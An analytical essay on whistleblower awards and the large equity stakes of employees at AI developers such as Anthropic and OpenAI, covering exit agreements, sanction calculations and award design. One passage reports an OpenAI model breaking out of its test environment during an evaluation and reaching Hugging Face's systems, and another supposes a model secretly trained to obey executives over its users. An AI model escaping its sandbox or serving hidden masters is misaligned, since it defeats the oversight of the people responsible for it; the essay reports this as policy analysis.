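Many people who go to the government have already reported the problem to their employer. According to SEC annual reports from the late 2010s, about 80% of the award recipients who were employees had first raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. Those in the second group may not have complained to anyone at work, so the share who did was probably lower. Court documents that Dey and colleagues collected for 1,926 qui tam suits identify 897 employees who had complained internally, which would be 47% of the suits if each employee filed separately. The rate among employees alone should be higher, because outsiders filed some of the other suits.

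These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that most whistleblowers bypass their employer to earn an award. But they can't rule out an effect of awards on internal reporting, because neither set includes a comparison with a time before awards existed. SEC recipients are also an unusual group, since the agency can pay more to people who report internally. And when a company fixes a problem after an employee complains, the employee may never contact the government. Better evidence comes from Dey and colleagues, who found that internal reporting did not noticeably fall when court rulings made qui tam suits more valuable.

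Awards could also weaken internal communication by making managers more secretive. In a theoretical model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng, a manager who discovers a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who can then fix it or report it to a regulator. Moderate awards produce some reports and many repairs. If awards are too large, managers stop telling workers about defects because they expect the workers to report them, according to the McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*.

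Suppose a repair would save the company $5 million and a report would cost it $20 million. Telling the worker about the problem is worthwhile only if the chance of a report is below 20%. If a larger award raises that chance from 10% to 30%, the manager says nothing, and the problem is neither repaired nor reported.

Zheng points to the blood-testing company Theranos, whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled information about its faulty devices. But Holmes was deceiving investors and patients, so she had reason to hide this information even if no employee could earn an award. The model applies better to an honest manager with an awkward problem, such as an unintended safety flaw. It also assumes that the manager finds the problem first, whereas a billing clerk may notice false invoices while processing them.

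## How large equity stakes change the decision at AI developers

The inequality for an insider's decision includes L, the loss on company stock. L was probably close to zero for most people in the studies of awards, but employees of the leading AI developers often hold stock worth millions of dollars, which can make L larger than any other cost of reporting. Some of this stock is vested, meaning the employee already owns it. The rest is unvested, and the employee has to stay at the company to earn it.

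### Stock options at companies that misreported

A company that inflates its profits has a reason to give ordinary employees stock options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth more while false accounts keep the share price up. Suppose an employee can pay $20 for a share that trades at $25. If news of the fraud cuts the price by 20%, to $20, a shareholder loses a fifth of their money, but the option holder loses the whole $5 gain.

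Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this pattern in 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies. From the start of the alleged misreporting until its discovery, these companies granted rank-and-file employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. They also granted more than in their own years without violations. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid allegations from whistleblowers. Fortune (2017) gives a smaller increase, 14%, probably because it uses a different comparison. The lawsuits date from 1996 to 2011, so hardly any employees could have expected an SEC award.

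The extra options that violators granted seem too small to keep most employees quiet about a fraud. At a company worth $2 billion with 5,000 employees, the difference between 2.49% and 1.62% is options on about $3,500 of extra stock per employee. Posner (2016), summarizing the study for a law firm's blog, wrote that violators may grant options in "an attempt to discourage whistleblowing," which would be more plausible if the company gave most of the options to the few employees who could see the fraud.

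Sloan (2016), discussing the study, called its evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects." Another explanation is that the options came first and encouraged employees to help inflate the results. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when companies increased option pay for ordinary staff, they also did more to manage their reported earnings through real business decisions, such as offering discounts in December to bring sales forward. The link was weaker where outsiders watched the company more closely. An employee who took part in misconduct has more to fear from reporting it and would get a smaller SEC award.

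Closer scrutiny could also explain why employees made fewer allegations. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), monitors seem to pay more attention to a company's accounts when its staff receive large equity grants. If auditors find a problem first, employees have less reason to report it.

On the other hand, the study could understate the effect. If options keep employees quiet, some frauds at the companies that granted the most options never came to light, and those companies are missing from the lawsuits or are even counted as honest.

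The form of the equity may matter as well as the amount. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) examined how pay and rewards for whistleblowing work together. It found that unrestricted stock, which a manager is free to sell, made whistleblowing less likely, according to *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*. One possible reason is that a manager who can sell soon benefits from keeping a problem hidden until then, while one who has to hold the stock for years will probably still own it when the problem comes out. Limits on selling could therefore encourage reporting. Vesting may not, because a company that fires an employee can keep the unvested stock.

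None of this research involved stakes as large as those at AI developers. It provides weak evidence that small equity grants discourage employees from reporting misconduct, and it does not show how someone with $10 million to lose would behave.

### What employees of Anthropic and OpenAI own

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October 2026. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after selling shares to investors at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, its 5,300 employees held equity worth about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each on average (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*). At the first day's closing price of $97.17, their equity was worth more than $270 billion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record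 IPO*).

The total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) covers options on 1.77 billion shares and another 1.03 billion restricted stock units, as listed in the final prospectus. Restricted stock units are promises to give employees shares once they have worked for a set time. The total does not subtract taxes or the roughly $5.2 billion that employees must pay to exercise their options, an average of $2.91 per share. It also excludes shares that employees already own outright.

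Much of this equity is still unvested. The Queenslander's *Anthropic float a windfall for staff with stock options* (2026) reports that option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion (61%) had vested. None of the restricted stock units in the total had met their service condition by the listing. If the same share of options was vested in November, the equity divides as follows.

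| Holding | Value at $83 a share, after the cost of buying the shares |
|---|---|
| Vested options | $87 billion |
| Unvested options | $55 billion |
| Restricted stock units, all unvested | $85 billion |

Employees would therefore have to stay at Anthropic to collect about 60% of this money.

The average of $44 million is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of the current staff joined later, when the company was already worth far more than in its early years. Options granted through 2023 let employees buy shares for an average of 52 cents. The calculation also divides the total among current employees only, though former employees may hold some of the options.

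The prospectus does not show how the equity is distributed, so the available figures are estimates. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each. Fore cites a lower estimate of at least 400. If Hill is right, about 11% of the staff together hold at least $60 billion, a quarter of the total. Hill also estimates that up to 2,800 employees, just over half of the staff, hold more than $10 million each. The median holding is therefore probably around $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean.

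Anthropic employees cannot sell all their shares at once. Those who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

Shares in OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, aren't publicly traded, so employees who want to sell theirs mostly depend on sales that the company organizes. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had held at least eight of these sales in five years, which brought employees more than $9 billion. In August it completed another sale, worth about $7 billion, for current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 李's *IPO前再套现* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

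OpenAI filed confidential listing documents in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing (Quartz, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

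### How reporting can cost an employee equity

Dismissal is the most direct threat to an employee's equity, since someone who loses their job normally loses their unvested stock. The company does not have to admit that it is retaliating. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and gave another reason, which she denies. An outsider can't tell which account is correct, and an employee thinking of reporting can't be sure what would happen to them.

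A private company can also exclude someone from its share sales, leaving them with vested stock they cannot easily sell. For an employee with $5 million in stock, a two-year wait costs about $290,000 at a discount rate of 3%, even if the price stays the same. The price could also fall. OpenAI's target valuation for new investment fell from at least $1.4 trillion in September 2026 to $1.25 trillion by December. Sayidali and colleagues argue that control over share sales gives AI companies enormous leverage over their staff. A public listing removes most of that leverage, because shareholders can then sell on the exchange once any temporary limits end.

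Clawback, in which a company takes back vested stock, is potentially the most damaging because employees think they have already earned that money. It can also affect people who have left. A company can do this only if a contract allows it, as OpenAI's exit agreements did.

The share price may also fall when the allegation becomes public. An anonymous tip protects against the other losses if the company never learns who sent it, but not against this one. The tipster can't lawfully avoid the loss by selling first, since it is illegal to trade on important information that other investors don't have. Unlike the options in the earlier example, Anthropic's would lose only a slightly larger percentage of their value than shares would. Employees pay an average of only $2.91 a share to exercise them, so a 20% fall in the share price from $83 would cut their gain by about 21%.

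A lower share price is a cost of reporting only if the problem would otherwise have stayed hidden. If a coworker or a journalist was about to expose it, the insider would have lost the money anyway.

Coworkers would lose money too. A 5% fall in Anthropic's shares from the offer price would cost its employees about $11.6 billion, or $2.2 million each on average. The Afghan school experiment suggests that people are reluctant to accept money for reports that hurt their colleagues. A report that lowered the share price could hurt thousands of colleagues, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

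### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement that would have permanently barred him from criticizing the company. He believed the refusal had cost him his vested equity, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

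Kokotajlo described his choice in a LessWrong comment on 11 May. Six days later, Kelsey Piper reported on the news site Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing their vested equity. The practice appears to have begun in 2017. The agreements also prohibited signers from mentioning their existence, which explains why outsiders had not heard of them. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the ban on criticism covered even facts that were already public.

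Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. The company told former employees in a memo that it had never done so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised to remove the clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release most former employees who had signed them. Altman said he had not known about the clawback terms, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had approved them.

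Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, but he could not have known he would. His decision shows that some people will risk most of their wealth with no prospect of an award. He had not yet decided what to say about OpenAI, and wrote that he wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future."

More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. This number indicates how effective the threat was, but not how many reports it prevented. Many of the signers probably had nothing to report, and some may have signed without much thought.

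In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, alleging that the company's nondisclosure agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. Rule 21F-17, the main provision on such agreements, prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC. The SEC can punish a company for imposing an agreement that does this, even if the company never enforces it and no employee stays silent because of it. This matters because, as Bullock and Arnold note, people may keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit that the company would lose.

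The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. A whistleblower whose tip led to a penalty of that size could receive between $1.8 million and $5.4 million. But the penalty would matter little to a company worth $852 billion. If each of 500 signers had $1 million in vested equity, the clauses would put $500 million at risk, almost 28 times the penalty.

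Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has disclosed whether the complaint led to any action. The rule protects only people who contact the SEC about securities violations, so even a successful case would not have protected those who want to warn the public that an AI system is dangerous.

Anthropic responded to the affair by removing similar terms from its standard severance agreements and saying it would not enforce the existing ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, scores companies on whether they state that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. By January 2026, Anthropic was the only major AI company with full marks, while OpenAI and Google had seven out of ten and Meta and xAI had zero. Bullock and Arnold argue that such promises do not change the law, so another company could still write contracts like OpenAI's.

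### How large a sanction would cover the loss

Suppose an employee has $10 million in company stock, half of it unvested. If the employee reports wrongdoing, there is a 60% chance that the company fires them and they lose the unvested half, an expected loss of $3 million. The share price also falls by 5%, which costs them $250,000 on the vested half. The total expected loss, L, is $3.25 million.

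The report has a 10% chance of success and would earn 20% of the sanction, so its expected award is 2% of the sanction. The sanction would have to reach $162.5 million before the award alone covered the loss. In general, the break-even sanction is

S = (a·U + f·V) / (p·s)

where U is the unvested stock, V is the vested stock, a is the chance of losing the unvested part and f is the fall in the share price. As before, p is the chance of success and s is the award share. The table changes one assumption at a time.

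| Change to the example | Expected loss of equity | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $3.25 million | $162.5 million |
| Award share is 30% | $3.25 million | $108 million |
| Chance of success is 18.5%, as in qui tam suits | $3.25 million | $88 million |
| Chance of dismissal is 10% | $750,000 | $37.5 million |
| Share price falls by 30% | $4.5 million | $225 million |
| Company also has a 50% chance of taking the vested half | $5.6 million | $281 million |
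| Next employer replaces $2 million of the unvested stock | $2.05 million | $102.5 million |
| Employee has left and all $10 million is vested | $500,000 | $25 million |
| Stake is $44 million, half of it unvested | $14.3 million | $715 million |

Few cases lead to sanctions as large as $162.5 million, which is about 15% of all the money the SEC ordered wrongdoers to pay in fiscal 2026. In Jochnowitz and colleagues' data, the average sanction in award-eligible SEC actions from 2011 to 2025 was about $18 million. A sanction of that size would give the employee an expected award of about $350,000, or 11% of the loss.

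The chance of dismissal matters more than the award percentage. Raising the award from 20% to the legal maximum of 30% cuts the necessary sanction by a third, while lowering the chance of dismissal from 60% to 10% cuts it by more than three-quarters. The 60% figure is close to the 56% firing rate in the court documents that Dey and colleagues studied. An anonymous tip might make dismissal much less likely, unless only a few people could have known about the problem.

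Losing unvested stock may hurt a talented engineer less than the example assumes, because the stock is partly payment for work they have not done yet, and a new employer will pay them for those same years. But the new employer has no reason to match stock that has multiplied in value since the old company granted it. Suppose the $5 million of unvested stock was worth $2 million when granted, and a rival offers a new $2 million grant. The engineer then loses a net $3 million, which is the case in the table.

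The calculation omits several factors that increase the sanction the employee would need. A four-year wait for the award, at a 3% discount rate, raises the required sanction to $183 million, and lost salary would raise it further. Risk aversion has a much greater effect. If the employee has no other savings and values each doubling of wealth equally, as in the earlier example of a relator, the necessary award rises from $32.5 million to about $600 million, which implies a sanction of $3 billion. That award would be more than twice the largest the SEC has granted so far, so the program could not realistically compensate this employee for the risk.

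The result implies that an award would rarely change the decision of an employee with a large stake. Such an employee might still report, but M, the moral value of reporting, would have to make up for most of the loss. In the example, an employee who expected no award would still report if seeing the wrong exposed was worth more than $3.25 million to them, about a third of their stock. Kokotajlo put a much larger share of his wealth at risk.

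### When large stakes are less of an obstacle

Employees who have already sold stock can bear a loss more easily, although selling does little to reduce L itself. In the example, $3 million of the $3.25 million loss comes from unvested stock, which the employee can't sell. But someone with several million dollars in cash could wait years for an award without the hardship that some drug company relators suffered. If the employee in the example also had $20 million from earlier sales, the award they would need after allowing for risk would fall from about $600 million to about $60 million.

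That is still a very large award, but OpenAI's share sales may have made many employees more willing to report for moral reasons. People will probably give up more to do what they think is right as they get richer, and someone who never needs to work again has little to fear from losing a job.

Former employees have no job or unvested stock to lose. In the example, a former employee with $10 million in vested stock needs a sanction of $25 million, less than a sixth of what a current employee needs. The same pattern appears in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter calling on AI companies to let staff speak publicly about risks. Eight of the 13 signers had left OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to use his name.

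The signers' later jobs also suggest that speaking up does less harm to a career in AI than in the drug industry, where few relators kept working after their cases. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two of the former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. But these are prominent researchers with rare skills, and they had signed a general warning instead of accusing an employer of fraud. Former employees are also at a disadvantage because they lose access to documents and their knowledge soon goes out of date in such a fast-changing field.

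Shareholders may even gain from a report. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents the argument that long-term shareholder wealth depends partly on stopping fraud before it gets out of control, so executives who own stock should be more willing to report. The same could apply to a dangerous AI system. Suppose a hidden flaw has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that would cut the share price by 80%. The expected loss is 16% of the share price. If a report leads the company to fix the flaw but lowers the price by 5%, shareholders are better off on average by 11% of the original price.

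For the employee in the example, that is a gain of $550,000 on the vested half, compared with an expected loss of $3 million on the unvested half. All the shareholders benefit from the report, but only the person who made it risks being fired. An employee who plans to sell before the flaw is likely to become public would not share in the gain.

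## What a reward could cover at AI developers, and how to design one

An insider at an AI developer can earn an award today only if the misconduct falls under a law that offers awards. The SEC program and the False Claims Act mostly deal with deception, but many of the dangers that AI employees might want to report don't involve deception.

| What the insider reports | Is an award available? |
|---|---|
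| The company misled investors about safety or security | Yes, from the SEC, if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| The company made false statements to get federal money | Yes, through a qui tam suit |
| Someone smuggled AI chips | A Senate bill would create one |
| The company violated California's AI safety law | No |
| The company plans a dangerous but lawful release | No |
| Company leaders are trying to gain illegitimate power | Only if they also defraud investors or the government |

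### Reports that could earn an award

Federal law prohibits lying to investors in private companies as well as listed ones, so the SEC program covers OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, a developer might tell investors that nobody had stolen its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) when it knew of a theft. An engineer who reported this could receive an award if the lie was important to investors and the SEC collected enough money. The engineer would receive nothing for reporting weak security that the company had described honestly.

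A large fraud at a private company can lead to a small sanction. Theranos raised more than $700 million from investors, but when Elizabeth Holmes settled with the SEC in 2018, her penalty was $500,000, which is below the threshold for a whistleblower award.

The False Claims Act covers developers that get federal money by lying about a model's safety, security or test results. The nearest precedents concern cybersecurity. In 2025, Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its defense contracts. The former employee who sued received about $1.5 million.

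The award in such a case depends on how the court measures the government's loss. Suppose a developer wins a $30 million contract by falsely certifying that its model weights are secure. If the court counts the whole price as the loss, triple damages are $90 million, and a whistleblower whose case the government joins would receive $13.5 million to $22.5 million. If the loss is the $2 million that proper security would have cost, the award would be $900,000 to $1.5 million. The lie must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay, which is hard to show if the agency learned the truth and kept paying.

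A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defense secretary to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Contractors would then make more statements that could be false, so the bill might widen the reach of the False Claims Act without mentioning awards.

Chip smuggling suits the SEC's model best. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Beri and Baker suggest that whistleblowers could help the Commerce Department find violations. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Because a fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, smuggling $50 million of chips could lead to a $100 million fine and an award of $10 million to $30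 million.

People who see smuggling are likely to work for distributors, shipping firms or data centers, so few would lose a fortune in AI stock by reporting it. But the government may struggle to collect a fine from a shell company abroad. Some witnesses will live outside the United States, and Beri and Baker propose offering them S visas, which the government gives to informants.

### Dangerous acts that break no law

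Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the risk in advance and warned the government. The employee would not have earned an award, because awards are a share of sanctions and a lawful test leads to none.

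*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, gives a similar example. A company releases a model even though its own tests show that users can trick it into giving very effective help with biological weapons. The release may be lawful, but lying about the test results could violate securities law or California's AI safety law. Whether an employee has a violation to report may therefore depend more on what the company said than on how dangerous the model is.

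An attempt by company leaders to gain illegitimate power raises the same difficulty. Suppose executives secretly train a model to obey them over the people who use it. A relator may have a case if they sell it to a federal agency and lie about how it behaves, but if they keep it for their own use and tell nobody, they may not have defrauded anyone. California's law might not apply either, because a model that obeys the executives who use it may not pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The definition covers models that help create weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escape their developer's or user's control.

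### Fines too small to pay for an award

An AI safety law that imposes fines could pay awards from them, but the fines may be too small. The main American example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). It requires developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

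SB 53 does not provide whistleblower awards. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so an award at the SEC's top rate of 30% would be at most $300,000. If the SEC's threshold also applied, there would be no award, because sanctions must exceed $1 million. The employee in the earlier example, who had $10 million in stock, expected to lose $3.25 million by reporting. Even if success were certain, $300,000 would cover only 9% of that loss. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Thirty percent of that is $3 million, still slightly less than the employee's expected loss.

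The SEC's record award of $279 million required sanctions of at least $930 million. Penalties under SB 53 could reach $930 million only if there were 930 violations and each drew the maximum penalty of $1 million.

Other laws and proposals allow much larger fines. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also caps fines at $1 million per violation but counts each day as a separate violation. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for breaking its rules on general-purpose models, and up to 7% for prohibited uses of AI. The table assumes a developer with $5 billion in revenue.

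| Law or proposal | Maximum penalty | 30% of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Great American AI Act draft, violation lasting 100 days | $100 million | $30 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $150 million | $45 million |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | $350 million | $105 million |

None of these would pay awards, so the last column is hypothetical. With a 30% share and a 10% chance of success, the employee in the example would need a sanction of about $108 million. The European maximums are high enough, and so is the House draft's if a violation lasts 109 days. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a large fine would probably lead to years of appeals before any award.

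### What the federal bills offer

Three federal proposals would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but none includes an award. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill covers reports of federal law violations and of substantial and specific dangers. An employee who suffers retaliation could get their job back, double back pay and damages, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026).

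In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass.

The Great American AI Act draft also offers reinstatement and double back pay. It defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law, but it refers to a statute for federal employees that protects reports of substantial and specific dangers, so it may also cover reports about some lawful conduct. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI model development, which could block parts of SB 53.

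In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It focuses on audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

None of the three whistleblower proposals had become law by late August 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

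Even if Congress passes one of these bills, double back pay may leave out much of what an AI employee loses. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half of that pay is equity, an engineer who is out of work for two years would receive about $1.1 million if the court doubles only the cash pay, and about $2.2 million if it also doubles the equity. The law on unvested equity is unsettled, so the engineer could not know in advance which sum the court would award.

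SB 53 offers even less certainty. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the law's remedies as limited to injunctions and lawyers' fees. An employee can also sue under California's general whistleblower law, because SB 53 leaves other remedies in place. But SB 53's own protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents.

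### Who has proposed awards for AI

Beri and Baker make the most specific proposal. They would pay AI whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanction, as the SEC does, or more if sanctions are too low to provide a strong incentive. They argue that Givati's model supports generous awards in AI because both the wrongdoer's gain and the whistleblower's loss are likely to be unusually large. They would introduce the program gradually, because companies might use a very generous one as an argument against other rules, such as audits. They know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, a more theoretical one by Wu (2025).

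The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) wants better protection for whistleblowers instead. Its guide in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, by Ganz and Koch (2026), calls for fines on companies that retaliate, set as a share of revenue and ideally paid to the person harmed, but does not recommend an award. Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, suggest a maximum fine of 1% of worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

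A payment of $50 million would be about 15 times the employee's expected loss in the example. However, the employee would have to prove retaliation to receive it, regardless of how useful the report was. A tipster who exposed a grave danger and stayed anonymous would receive nothing, while someone whose report was an honest mistake could become rich if the company fired them for it. Splitting the fine between the victim and the government would reduce this problem.

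### A percentage, a fixed sum or the lost stock

An award set as a percentage of the fine is funded by the wrongdoer, but it is small when the fine is small and zero when there is no fine. A fixed award, such as $5 million for a confirmed report of a serious hidden danger, would not depend on the fine. But it could break Beri and Baker's rule that the award must be smaller than the sanction, which prevents the company and the whistleblower from colluding. Under SB 53, a company could break the law on purpose, pay a $1 million fine and split the $5 million award with the employee who reported it. A company with $500 million in revenue is unlikely to stage a public violation for $4 million, but the rule would matter in a program that covered small developers.

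Large fixed sums also attract weak reports from people with little to lose. If a true report has a 25% chance of success, an employee who expects to lose $3.25 million by reporting needs an award of $13 million. In the earlier example, where the honest insider held no stock, an award of $800,000 was enough, and a mistaken report was worth filing for any award above $500,000. Large equity stakes therefore make it much harder to attract informed insiders without also attracting speculative claims.

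Replacing lost stock mostly avoids this problem because people who lost nothing would receive nothing. Gitau and colleagues suggest accelerated vesting, which would give whistleblowers their unvested stock at once, and compare its effect to that of SEC awards. But if employees get the stock only when their report succeeds, and the chance of success is 10%, the stock covers only a tenth of their expected loss. They should instead get it if the company retaliated against a reasonable report. Courts could order the company to hand over shares rather than cash, which would avoid arguments about what a private company's stock is worth.

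The best design may be to replace all the stock a whistleblower loses to retaliation and to pay a moderate award for reports that prove useful. The award would then not have to make up for the lost stock, which is the largest loss.

### Paying for a proven danger

The federal bills protect people who reasonably believe a danger exists. That standard is sensible for job protection but too loose for rewards, because experts can sincerely disagree about how dangerous a model is. A stricter program could pay only if government testers reproduced the danger and records showed that the company knew about it but neither fixed nor disclosed it.

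The second condition resembles wording in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act that covers a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove those words because they are undefined and a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. The condition would do less harm in an awards program, because an employee who failed to meet it would lose a payment but keep their protection from dismissal.

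It would also stop safety researchers from collecting awards simply for finding the dangers they are paid to find. Beri and Baker suggest limiting awards for auditors for a similar reason. The SEC's 120-day wait for compliance officers could serve as a template, but a company can release an AI model in much less time, so the exception for imminent harm would be important.

Few agencies could judge such reports today. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year, and tips about AI would require more technical knowledge. Under the Great American AI Act draft, companies would send incident reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. Large developers would also have to hire licensed auditors and give them access to unredacted records. An auditor could check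 an insider's claim without the insider copying any files. But the developer would hire the auditor, and the draft would end the Center's mandate after three years, less than the four years the average qui tam suit takes.

If a danger breaks no law, there is no fine to fund an award, so the money would have to come from taxpayers, donors or a levy on the industry. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $5 million a year from a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, enough for one fixed award of the size suggested above. Donors could act without waiting for Congress, but they can't demand a company's records to check a report.

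The designers of any program must also decide whether to reward people who took part in the misconduct. Most people who understand a dangerous model well will have helped build it, and at least a fifth of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were complicit in the wrongdoing. Excluding them all would lose some of the best witnesses. A fairer rule would exclude an executive who ordered a cover-up but not an engineer who followed instructions. The SEC also pays less to people who profited from the misconduct. At an AI developer, that rule could reduce the reward for every employee with stock, so a new program would need an exception for ordinary stock pay.

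### Secrets, false alarms and unwilling governments

Awards could encourage employees to reveal trade secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, companies could obtain their rivals' secrets by hiring away employees. It also warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others copy it. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Unless Congress widened that immunity, an award for reporting dangers that break no law could tempt employees to make disclosures for which they could be sued or prosecuted.

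An award available only for confidential reports gives insiders a reason to go to the government before the press. A reward program could also refuse model weights and ask tipsters to tell investigators where to look for evidence.

Some warnings are impossible to verify, because if a predicted disaster does not happen, the company may have judged the risk correctly, been lucky, or acted quickly on the warning. Paying only for test results that others can reproduce would exclude most of these warnings, but it would also exclude true reports about leaders' intentions, which may rest on a single private conversation. Awards are therefore poorly suited to exposing an attempt to gain illegitimate power until there are documents or code to show for it.

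An award also depends on the government's willingness to enforce the law and pay. The SEC's awards fell by 90% in two years even though the award percentages did not change. The risk is greatest if the accused executives have allies in government, because the officials who receive the report may not want to act on it. Both SB 53 and the House draft exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

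Having several independent places to report would help. The House draft would let state attorneys general who opt in sue developers, and would protect people who report concerns to members of Congress. Letting insiders sue on their own, as the False Claims Act does through qui tam suits, would make them less dependent on officials. But lawyers would rarely take a case worth only $1 million, and the Justice Department can ask courts to dismiss qui tam suits.

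### Steps that cost less than an award

Reducing an insider's losses can do more to encourage reporting than increasing the award, and it costs the government much less. The table uses the earlier example of an employee with $10 million in stock, half of it unvested, who has a 10% chance of success and would receive 20% of the sanction. In the starting case, the company also has a 50% chance of taking back the vested half. Each row adds one step to those above it.

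| Step | Expected loss of equity | Sanction needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $5.6 million | $281 million |
| Ban on clawback | $3.25 million | $162.5 million |
| Courts restore unvested stock after half of dismissals | $1.75 million | $87.5 million |
| Anonymity cuts the chance of dismissal from 60% to 10% | $500,000 | $25 million |
| Expert staff raise the chance of success to 25% | $500,000 | $10 million |

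Raising the award share from 20% to 30% without any of these steps would reduce the necessary sanction only to about $188 million. The probabilities are guesses, and anonymity will not help much when only three people know about the problem. But even if each step were half as effective, together they would reduce the necessary sanction more than the larger award would.

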